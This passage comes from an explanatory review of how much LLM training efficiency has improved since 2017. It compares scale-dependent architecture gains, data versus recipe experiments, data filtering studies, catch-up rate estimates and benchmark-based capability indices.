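| LSTM to a Transformer sized by the Kaplan rule | 725 | 352 |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 6,930 | 3,360 |

Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, a major machine learning meeting, gives the first version's total of 6,930. In the revised version, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years averages about 2.1-fold a year.

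That leaves the total 6.5 times short of 22,000. The total excludes tokenizers and data because the evidence on them was so uncertain. Adding both at their full estimated values would bring it to about 17,000. But the range Ho and colleagues gave around their figure is so wide that a total of a few hundred would also have fallen inside it, so the close match is weak confirmation. The breakdown is more informative than the total. If the breakdown is roughly right, most of the gains that seemed to come from a steady series of discoveries came from a single one, whose value grew as companies spent more on compute.

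### Holding compute fixed

On this account, progress would have been much slower if training runs had stayed small. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares the two cases for 2017 to 2025. With compute growing as it did historically, methods became 21,400 times as efficient as the LSTM, a gain of about 3.5-fold a year. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they became only 155 times as efficient, or about 1.9-fold a year.

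Both figures rest on the first version of the experiments, which gave a larger estimate for the Transformer. The 155 figure is also Forethought's own interpretation of the results. One passage in the first version gives only 20-fold progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with the 91-fold gain that the same version reports for the Transformer alone at 2017 compute levels. Forethought's figure matches the fitted curves better.

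Even an average of 1.9-fold a year overstates how steady progress at a fixed scale was, because almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer at the start of the period. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the Chinchilla rule adds almost nothing. Everything else contributed a 2.6-fold gain, or about 13% a year over eight years, not counting any improvement in data.

These results also change what to expect from a freeze on compute. If methods improve by a fixed factor each year at every scale, developers who stopped building larger models would keep getting more efficient at nearly the old rate. If most of the improvement comes from using the same methods at larger scale, progress would slow sharply once compute stopped growing. Forethought adds that when the useful ideas differ from one scale to another, slow past progress at a small scale is a poor guide to how much there is to find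 at a larger one.

### The choice of reference, and what "since 2017" means

The rate of progress also depends on which older method it is measured against. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods every year and differ only in compute, which grows. The series improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because its advantage grows with compute. Its advantage over a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, is 2-fold in every year, so the annual improvement is zero.

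Both measurements are correct. At 63% a year, the measured gain over the LSTM would reach 19-fold in six years even if researchers had discovered nothing in that time. A high historical rate measured against an old method therefore does not mean that current methods are still improving.

The gain since 2017 therefore depends on which design is the baseline, because the paper that introduced the Transformer came out in June of that year. The gain by 2023 is the full 3,360-fold if the baseline is an LSTM in January 2017, but only 3.7 × 2.6, or a little under 10-fold, if it is a Transformer in December, which already includes the 352-fold part.

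Over six years, that remainder is only about 1.5-fold a year. Including tokenizers and data at their highest values would raise it to nearly 50-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated that the required compute halved every eight months, which would have given 512-fold over the same period. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar conclusion about changes to the learning algorithm itself, counting the Transformer and then perhaps another factor of 10 since 2018. But it relies largely on the same experiments, so it isn't independent support.

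From the later starting point, developers would keep the Transformer and only have to make up for five or six years of refinements, while from the earlier one they would have to build an enormous LSTM. That LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a modern training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, if it kept improving along its fitted curve that far.

### How far the curves can be trusted

Most of the argument depends on that "if". Epoch AI pointed out that the first version used LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to draw conclusions about runs of up to 10²³. Even the 2023 point on the compute trend is about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM data. The revised version increased the largest LSTM from 11.2 million to 20.5 million parameters. With training text growing in proportion, this takes about 3.4 times the compute, which shortens the extrapolation by only half an order of magnitude.

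Small errors in slope matter a great deal in an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude of compute. If the gain grows as a power of compute, changing the exponent by 0.1 changes the answer about threefold, and a change of roughly 0.06 is enough to turn 725 into 352. The revision halved the estimated gain from the Transformer without changing the basic method, and the size of that revision is probably a better guide to the uncertainty than the precision of either number.

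Slopes measured elsewhere vary by more than this. In the first version, the Transformer's exponent was 0.094, close to the result of one similar study. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154, using different text and a different tokenizer. The gain depends on the ratio of the Transformer's slope to the LSTM's, which may be more stable than either slope alone, but nobody has tested this at large scale.

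The conversion between compute and dates is also uncertain. Chinchilla, from 2022, used about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 45 times what the trend gives for 2023. For the largest models, the same curves would give a bigger gain and require an even longer extrapolation.

The LSTM may also perform better with more tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They took their settings from a careful 2017 study and improved on them. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network to stop it from memorizing its training text, lowered one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. This is a large effect, and other settings could matter as much. They also found that one layer beat two at both the smallest and the largest sizes. A single layer was therefore a fair choice for their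 experiments, though much larger LSTMs might still benefit from more layers.

Something similar has already happened with optimizers. Researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam for Transformers, until later work found that the right settings nearly close the gap. If better settings gave the LSTM a steeper curve, the extrapolated gain would shrink. But these experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, so they would miss any extra advantage Transformers have on long documents.

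Evidence from outside language modeling is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, who found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech sounds. They also cite studies that found little difference in slope between architectures. The finding that the Transformer's advantage widens over the range they measured seems fairly secure, but the size of that advantage at 10²² FLOP is much less certain.

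Scale-dependent architecture cannot explain all recent progress either. Epoch AI notes that AI models became more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely reason. The experiments also exclude post-training, which had become a major source of new abilities by 2025.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The small remainder since 2017 depends partly on the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. Gundlach and colleagues treated this gain as fixed, based on several comparisons that found about 2-fold or less. Forethought cites two later scaling studies that found the gain grows with compute. It was 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

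The two figures are far apart, and the larger one comes from the smaller training run, so at least one of them must be very inaccurate or describe a quite different setup. But if the gain were 7-fold at the scale of 2023 and everything else stayed the same, the improvement over a 2017 Transformer would rise from about 10-fold to about 34-fold. The hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts models would then also show progress against a dense Transformer, since that gap would widen too.

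This would strengthen the case that gains depend on scale and weaken the impression that little happened after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer recipes for these models may be scale-dependent, but say these fall outside the period they studied.

### Finding large gains in small experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had earlier divided improvements into "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" ones. They estimated the Transformer's gain from the translation results in the paper that introduced it. The smaller Transformer did at least as well as a rival that had used 23 times as much compute (7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP against 3.3 × 10¹⁸). The larger one performed about as well as a group of rival models that had used 52 times as much (1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP against 2.3 × 10¹⁹). Sanderson and colleagues therefore put the gain at 20-fold to 50-fold,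 not far below the 77-fold extrapolation for 2017. The agreement is useful because the two estimates rest on different kinds of evidence, although translation and predicting web text are different tasks.

They also tested several changes on two sizes of a small GPT-2-style model. Each number below is the compute-equivalent gain over the unmodified model of the same size, so a value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

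| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these, with a faster attention program | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classed the first two changes as compute-independent and the two kinds of attention as compute-dependent. Their experiments only weakly support this distinction. The supposedly compute-independent gains shrank as the model grew, with the combined gain falling by almost half, and the compute-dependent changes improved only to about break-even. The result for sparse attention also looks wrong. The larger model reached a lower loss with sparse attention than without modification (3.42 against 3.54), which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition.

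Multi-query attention is an odd test of training efficiency, because its purpose is to save memory when a finished model is producing text. In its original tests, it made this step about 12 times faster. The experiments did not cover the Transformer or mixture-of-experts models, which have the largest estimated gains among the changes that Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-dependent.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a co-author of this work, drew from it the stronger conclusion that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If so, researchers in 2017 lacked the compute to find many of the later improvements.

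A method that is most valuable at large scale can still be easy to notice at small scale. The Transformer was already far ahead of its rivals in its first translation runs, which were small by later standards. Sanderson and colleagues themselves say that researchers may first identify compute-dependent improvements in smaller experiments, and that mixture-of-experts methods were already useful in fairly small models. Discovery depends on whether small experiments can predict what will happen at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues saw the Transformer's steeper curve using models of at most 29 million parameters and eight graphics chips of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017.

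Josephson considers a version of this objection and replies that what counts as "small" has changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of current chips is small for a leading AI company but would have been a vast undertaking a few years earlier. This reply is reasonable for improvements that appear only at an intermediate scale. The Chinchilla rule is the clearest case, since its advantage nearly vanishes around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Transformer is a poor example of the problem, and it may also be unrepresentative because such a large improvement is easier to spot early than the many smaller ones that followed.

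## Data and model recipes from 2019 to 2025, trained in every combination

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues could not measure the gain from better text, and the upper estimate they borrowed, 3-fold, may be too low for measures other than loss on web text. For example, training on a collection full of mathematics may make a model much better at mathematics without helping it predict ordinary web pages.

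In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" is better data. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, also considers the term a bit of a misnomer. Millidge's main example compares two open models, Llama 2 and Qwen3, which have nearly the same architecture and training setup, although Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure web content such as old forum posts, which benchmarks don't test.

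*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Millidge, 2026) later described how this could work. A model learns the most common patterns in its training text first and rarer ones later. Advanced mathematics is rare in a general web crawl, so only a large model with a long training run learns it. If mathematics makes up much of the text, a small model learns it early.

Millidge offered this as a judgment from experience, without detailed measurements. The Qwen3 example also doesn't isolate the effect of better data, because its training set was larger too. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes's essay, raises another disputed case with the same problem. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of 2023 models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, with only about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher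 had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. DeepMind's engineers may also have been better at training models, and it's impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right.

Millidge suggested an experiment that could: train an old and a new recipe on old and new data, with the same compute each time.

### Forty-nine combinations

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published a larger version of that experiment. Patel had already suggested in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that developers had done more to broaden and improve training data than to make models learn more from each example.

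Patel and Han chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, which gives 49 combinations. A recipe consists of the architecture, optimizer, initial parameter values and training settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The first collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, has about a trillion English tokens. Wang, Fu and colleagues selected them from a much larger web collection with a trained classifier (*Ultra-FineWeb*, 2025).

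The experiment covered only pretraining, with five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The largest is slightly more than the original Transformer paper used. At each budget, Patel and Han tried models of several sizes and kept the size that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the same collection. Each point on their curves comes from at least three runs with different random seeds, but they ran each of the 49 combinations in the full grid only once, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Every model used the same tokenizer and passage length, so the results exclude gains from improving either.

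Loss works for choosing a model's size within one collection, but it can't be used to rank the collections, because some are easier to predict than others. A mathematics textbook is more predictable than a personal blog, which may change topic abruptly and mention the writer's friends by name. A model trained and tested on textbooks would therefore have a lower loss than one trained and tested on blogs, even if it were no more capable. Testing every model on the same text would favor whichever collection resembled that text most.

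Patel and Han instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They plotted the score against training compute for each combination. The multiplier is the compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times less compute the newer version needs to match the older version's score. If reaching that score takes 10¹⁹ FLOP with the older data and 8.3 × 10¹⁷ with the newer data, the gain is 12.

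These are the gains from 2019 to 2025 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, with one-standard-deviation ranges for the yearly rates. The six-year total for the joint measurement follows from its yearly rate:

| Change | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Better recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both, measured together | about 15 | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |
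| Both, multiplying the separate gains | 44 | 1.88 |

Data improvements were worth about three times as much as recipe improvements. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes had guessed that better data gave about an 8-fold gain in a similar comparison with GPT-2.

### Why the two gains do not multiply

Measured directly, the gain from the 2019 recipe on 2019 data to the 2025 recipe on 2025 data is about 15-fold, only a little more than the gain from data alone. Some overlap between gains is normal, and Gundlach and colleagues found it among recipe changes in their ablations.

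Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. They fitted a sum to the grid in which each recipe and each collection adds its own fixed number of points to the score. The sum accounts for 88% of the variance in scores. But it describes test scores across all 49 combinations at one budget, while the 15-fold gain compares two corners of the grid and converts points into compute. The conversion rate depends on how steep the curve is, so equal numbers of points can correspond to very different amounts of compute. The remaining 12% of the variance includes noise and any real interaction, which are hard to tell apart with one run per cell.

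The split between data and recipes therefore depends on which changes first. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 pair, changing the data first gives a 12-fold gain, and the new recipe then multiplies that by only about 1.25. Changing the recipe first gives a 3.7-fold gain, and the new data then multiplies that by about 4. Data contributes more in either order, but only slightly more when the recipe changes first.

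A joint rate of 1.57-fold a year is far below the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. The experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it misses the switch to that architecture, the largest single improvement found by both Ho and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues. It also uses different tests, and its training runs are too small to benefit from changes that help mainly at scale.

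### Recipes that keep large runs from failing

Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on recipes mattered little. Training adjusts a model's parameters using signals called gradients, which in a large model can grow out of control or shrink to nothing. Training can also run out of memory or become too slow to finish. Much of the research since 2019 went into preventing such failures, and changes that prevent them show no benefit in runs too small to have them.

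Millidge agrees that reliable scaling required a suitable objective, good data, a numerically stable architecture, an optimizer that kept making progress, and the systems to run it all. Models improved smoothly with more compute only when all of these were good enough. If GPT-2's recipe broke down beyond a certain size, no amount of compute would let it match a current large model, and 3.7 would be the wrong number for that comparison.

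Patel and Han acknowledge that, even at small scale, the recipe figure is less certain than its error bars imply. The main setting they tuned was the peak learning rate, which controls how strongly a model adjusts its parameters. For six of the recipes, they fitted a shared formula with one constant specific to each recipe. For OLMo-2, they used the settings its developers had published for small models, which may have given it an advantage. The recipe for the NeoX model did better than GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets but worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP. That reversal may be benchmark noise, since NeoX still had the lower loss on held-out educational text.

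### Filtering when models are larger

The data figure may not hold at larger scale either. Wang and colleagues compared FineWeb, a general web collection, with Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only its more educational pages. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens, but by 380 billion the FineWeb model was ahead on HellaSwag and several other tests. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, so Patel and Han worked in the range where strict filtering looks best.

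*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured this shift with more than 500 models. Its method ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top tenth. This gave a 4.7-fold gain over using the whole collection, which had already gone through basic cleaning. But the best share to keep grew with compute, from about 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to about 30% at 10²³. The fitted rule is

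percentage kept ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is training compute in FLOP. If the rule held that far, it would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The shift was much more gradual for models of a fixed size that simply trained on more text.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, went further and tried using no filters. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the data for as long as that helped. For a model with 15 million parameters, the raw text never beat any of the four looser filters, but for models with 330 million or more, it eventually beat all five filtered versions. Larger models even benefited from extra pages with their words in scrambled order.

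They estimated that, for a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, raw text would start to outperform text with basic cleaning at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP they give for the largest pretraining run, so developers still have good reason to clean their data. The two extrapolations also concern different steps, and strict selection from text that is already fairly clean could stop helping long before basic cleaning does.

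Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered collection beat a single pass over the collection it was filtered from, which was ten times as large. This held at several compute budgets, the largest about 2 × 10²² FLOP, but only with stronger weight decay, a setting that discourages a model from memorizing its training text. Patel and Han expect dozens of passes to do worse than a single pass over a larger, lower-quality collection, and Fang and colleagues also expect heavy repetition to do worse when data is much scarcer than compute.

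The data gain could also be larger at scale. A run of 6 billion tokens fits inside OpenWebText, so the collection's small size did not hurt results in this experiment. Chinchilla's training run would have needed about 155 passes over it. The grid therefore measures the value of choosing better text but almost none of the value of having more.

### Tests that suit the newer data

The Pile, an early collection, did much worse than OpenWebText. It mixes 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, and Patel and Han suggest that little of this helps with easy multiple-choice questions in plain English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a test of programming or law. Patel and Han estimated the Pile's multiplier by extrapolating a curve, so its exact value is uncertain.

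Newer collections also have an advantage because their makers choose filters by benchmark scores. For DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filter, the developers tried different sets of good examples and kept those that gave the best results. Wang and colleagues added candidate text to the last stage of a model's training and kept the kinds that improved its performance. This is a sensible way to build a collection, but part of the measured gain is a better fit to such benchmarks.

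*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* shows how large that effect can be. Choosing text to match ten benchmarks gave the best average score on those ten, but scored lower than the ordinary DCLM filter on 39 others (an average of 44.2 against 46.3). The gain over unfiltered text was 10.4-fold on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 1.8-fold on Winogrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to. An average such as Patel and Han's 12-fold can combine gains that differ by a similar amount between benchmarks.

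Small experiments can still help identify which data is better. Ai2, the research institute behind OLMo-2, found that it could predict how collections would rank on ARC-Easy and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from runs with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. However, the multiplier could still change with compute even if the ranking stays the same.

### Whether the text existed in 2017

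How much of the data gain was achievable in 2017 depends on where the data came from. Most of the collections in the grid are selections from Common Crawl, which has been saving web pages since 2007. For example, one record in Hugging Face's educational collection is a page last updated in 2011 and saved in 2013.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) come close to testing the question directly in *TiC-LM*. They sorted 114 monthly crawls from May 2013 to July 2024 by date and cleaned them with current rules. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on the May 2013 crawl scored 48.5 on a set of 22 tasks. A model trained on text from all the months scored 50.6, but it saw twice as many tokens, so the age of the text explains at most part of the difference. On these general tests, text from 2013 was nearly as good as text from 2024.

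The quantity of training data would have been less of a problem for small models than for large ones. After cleaning, each crawl contains 100 billion to 500 billion tokens. *CCNet* (2019) extracted 532 billion English tokens from a single crawl in February 2019. Plenty of older text exists too. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model pretrained on 460 billion tokens written before 2000, although that count may include repeated passes over the same text.

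But developers now commonly train on 15 trillion tokens or more, which takes about 59 crawls at the average size of those Li and colleagues used. At most 44 crawls date from before 2017. They contain about 11 trillion tokens between them, and many pages appear in more than one crawl. A developer in 2017 would have had to repeat text, filter it less or find other sources.

For smaller models, developers in 2017 had the web pages they needed but did not yet know how to process them. Hugging Face found that Common Crawl's plain-text versions of pages were poor training data, so it built FineWeb by extracting the text again from the original pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality filters help mainly by removing bad text, rather than by finding a small, excellent subset. Neither the extraction nor the filtering requires pages from after 2017.

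People could also have built the classifier behind UltraFineWeb in 2017. It uses fastText, a simple program from 2016, and can sort 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 ordinary processors. It was trained on 600,000 examples, half of them good. The good examples included textbook pages, pages that a language model had rated highly, and educational text that a language model had written. In 2017, people would have had to supply those ratings. At two minutes a page, rating 300,000 pages would take 10,000 hours, which a small team could finish in a year.

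Deciding what counts as a good example would have been harder. Testing a candidate set from scratch would have taken Wang and colleagues about 1,200 hours on an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Their shortcut takes 110 hours but requires a language model already trained on a trillion tokens. Researchers in 2017 would have had to run these experiments on slower chips, unless they already knew which examples were good. Filtering also could not have supplied text that did not exist yet, such as the worked solutions that experts and earlier models later produced to train reasoning models.

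## Matching a benchmark score with less training compute

Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, while leading AI companies often use more than 100,000 times as much. Nobody can afford to retrain models of that size with every combination of data and training recipe. But many of these larger models have public benchmark scores, and outsiders have estimated the training compute of some.

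The simplest way to use these records is to choose a level of performance, find the first model that reached it, and look for later models that reached it with less training compute. On a chart of training compute against release date, these models form a descending line. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a drop of one unit a year means the required compute falls tenfold a year. Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It requires no equation relating compute, time and performance, but it requires several models at nearly the same level, and there are often only a handful.

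### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

A variation on this approach compares two models trained with about the same amount of compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but does much better on MMLU.

GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token. The newer model, a mixture-of-experts model, has 20.9 billion parameters and uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token, according to OpenAI. By the usual rule, the same training compute is therefore enough to train it on almost 50 times as many tokens.

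Epoch AI expressed the higher score as a compute-equivalent gain by looking at how MMLU scores rose with pretraining compute among other GPT models. It used that trend to estimate how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The estimated gain is 2-fold to 5-fold a year, or 32-fold to about 3,000-fold over five years.

This estimate could be too low, because the curve is drawn as if compute alone improved the larger GPT models, which also had better methods. It could also be too high, because the newer model uses extra compute to reason in writing before it answers, and it may have learned from a larger model whose training compute is not counted.

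MMLU also can't track progress for much longer. OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on it, and Epoch AI notes that before GPT-5 came out, models had reached the ceiling on most tests where GPT-3 scored above a trivial level.

### Scher's estimate

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a much higher estimate. Scher drew lines on a graph for models from 2023 to 2025 and found gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

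Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each of 13 thresholds on the index, Scher kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through them.

| Index score of at least | Models on the line | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
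| 5 | 7 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 3 | 70 |
| 15 | 6 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 7 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | 16.6 |
| 35 | 5 | 25.9 |
| 40 | 6 | 16.5 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 55 | 2 | 11.3 |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7 |

Only one model had reached 65, so that threshold has no line. The median gain is 16-fold. The higher figure is a weighted average of the slopes, 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. Scher chose the weights by judgment and set them to zero for scores of 50 and above. Without the line for a score of 45, the same average would be about 25-fold.

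As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and outperformed it. A tenfold reduction in that time equals about 40-fold a year. Part of the improvement came from training the newer model to reason, but the two models were already very close in capability before post-training.

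Scher treated the result as provisional and, after considering other research, made a best guess of 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Catching up with an inefficient model

Critics objected that the high figures were due to a few unusual models. They argued that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had reached high scores by using a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any competent developer could then match them with much less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size.

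The line for a score of 45 shows the problem. It starts with Grok 3, but about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also scored above 45 and had used far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher agreed that researchers had not found a tenfold improvement in that week.

Scher then repeated the analysis without the two disputed models. The median stayed at 16-fold a year, and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. This refutes the claim that those models account for most of the result, as one critic conceded. The critic still doubted the method, because reasonable choices about which data to include gave rates from 1.15-fold to 19,000-fold a year for individual thresholds. Including Grok 4 gave a rate of more than 10¹⁶-fold a year for one threshold.

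*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a similar example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that reduction every month would cut training compute by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

Scher and the critic nevertheless made similar forecasts of how much less compute would be needed, by September 2026, to match a DeepSeek model that had used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. Scher predicted a 20-fold reduction and the critic about 13-fold. They disagreed more about what such a reduction would mean.

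### The catch-up rate and the frontier rate

The catch-up rate is how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The frontier rate is how fast software progress raises the capability of the best models at a given amount of compute.

Suppose a company with poor methods uses 10²⁵ FLOP to set a new record, and a more skilled competitor matches it a month later with 10²⁴. The line on the graph falls tenfold in a month. But the competitor could have done the same a month earlier, so the best available methods have not changed.

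Catching up is also easier than going first. Followers know that the goal is achievable, they can copy methods that have become public, and they can train on the leading model's outputs. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 to predict the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, according to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing it, even though little information was public.

The catch-up rate isn't necessarily higher, though. If extra compute barely improves the best models, a modest improvement in methods could help them as much as an enormous increase in compute.

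Scher explicitly estimated the catch-up rate. Much of the apparent conflict with the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues found arises because their study measured pretraining alone, while Scher's covers two recent years of finished models, which may have learned from one another.

Answering the 2017 question requires a rate closer to the frontier rate, because no 2017 model reached the capabilities in question. A catch-up line can start only when some model reaches the chosen level, and the earliest line in Scher's data starts in March 2023, with GPT-4. Compounding 16-fold a year over eight years gives a factor of about 4 billion, and 60-fold gives about 170 trillion, but neither number measures the compute an enlarged 2017 model would have needed.

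### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

To follow progress for longer than a single benchmark allows, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind combined many benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and assumed that the score depends on the gap between them:

score = σ(s × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

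The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark has its own value of s, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve.

They fitted all these numbers jointly to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The formula depends only on differences, so the scale has no natural zero. They set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of what ambiguous words refer to, and set s to 1 for that benchmark.

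On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, which hardly separates them. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and the same s, it predicts 40% and 66%.

The fit uses neither dates nor training compute, so it doesn't assume any trend. The capability of the best models still rose steadily, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A single number hides differences between models. For example, Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on a test that uses images.

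In October 2025, Epoch AI launched a continually updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the same approach with larger numbers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. However, the index measures total progress, including the effect of larger training runs.

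### Turning capability into compute

To separate out software progress, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln F + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability additional compute brings, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Models of different sizes trained with the same recipe share the same b, so comparing them gives k. Three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. Their average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

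Estimating k within model families avoids attributing gains from better methods to compute. That error is part of the problem Whitfill identified in estimates from published results. Once k is known, every other model's b is the part of its capability that compute does not explain. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is the frontier rate in units of capability. With training compute held fixed, software progress would have raised capability each year by about half the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

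Converting this into compute takes one more step. Suppose that last year's methods need F₀ to reach some capability, and this year's methods need F₁. Then

k × ln F₀ + b = k × ln F₁ + b + Δb

where Δb is the year's improvement. The b on each side cancels, which leaves F₀/F₁ = exp(Δb/k). With the average values, this is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, which the paper rounds to 6-fold a year.

Using each family's k separately shows how fragile the result is:

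| Family used to estimate k | k | Δb per year | Gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

The rounded values for LLaMA 3.1 give exp(0.40/0.12), or 28, rather than 20. Rounding can explain the difference, since a k of 0.125 and a Δb of 0.395 would give just under 24, which rounds to 20 at one significant figure.

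A small k raises the estimate in two ways. If compute adds less capability, better methods must explain more of the past improvement, so Δb is larger. Each unit of capability is also worth more compute, because Δb is divided by a smaller number. Four models from one company are therefore enough to change the estimate from 4-fold to 20-fold. The paper treats the LLaMA 3.1 result as suspect but keeps it for lack of a strong reason to leave it out.

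Other choices move the estimate about as much:

| Approach | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| k from the three families, following the most capable models | 6 |
| k from the three families, following the models with the highest b | 9 |
| k from all models, following the most capable models | 2.7 |
| k from all models, following the models with the highest b | 3.5 |
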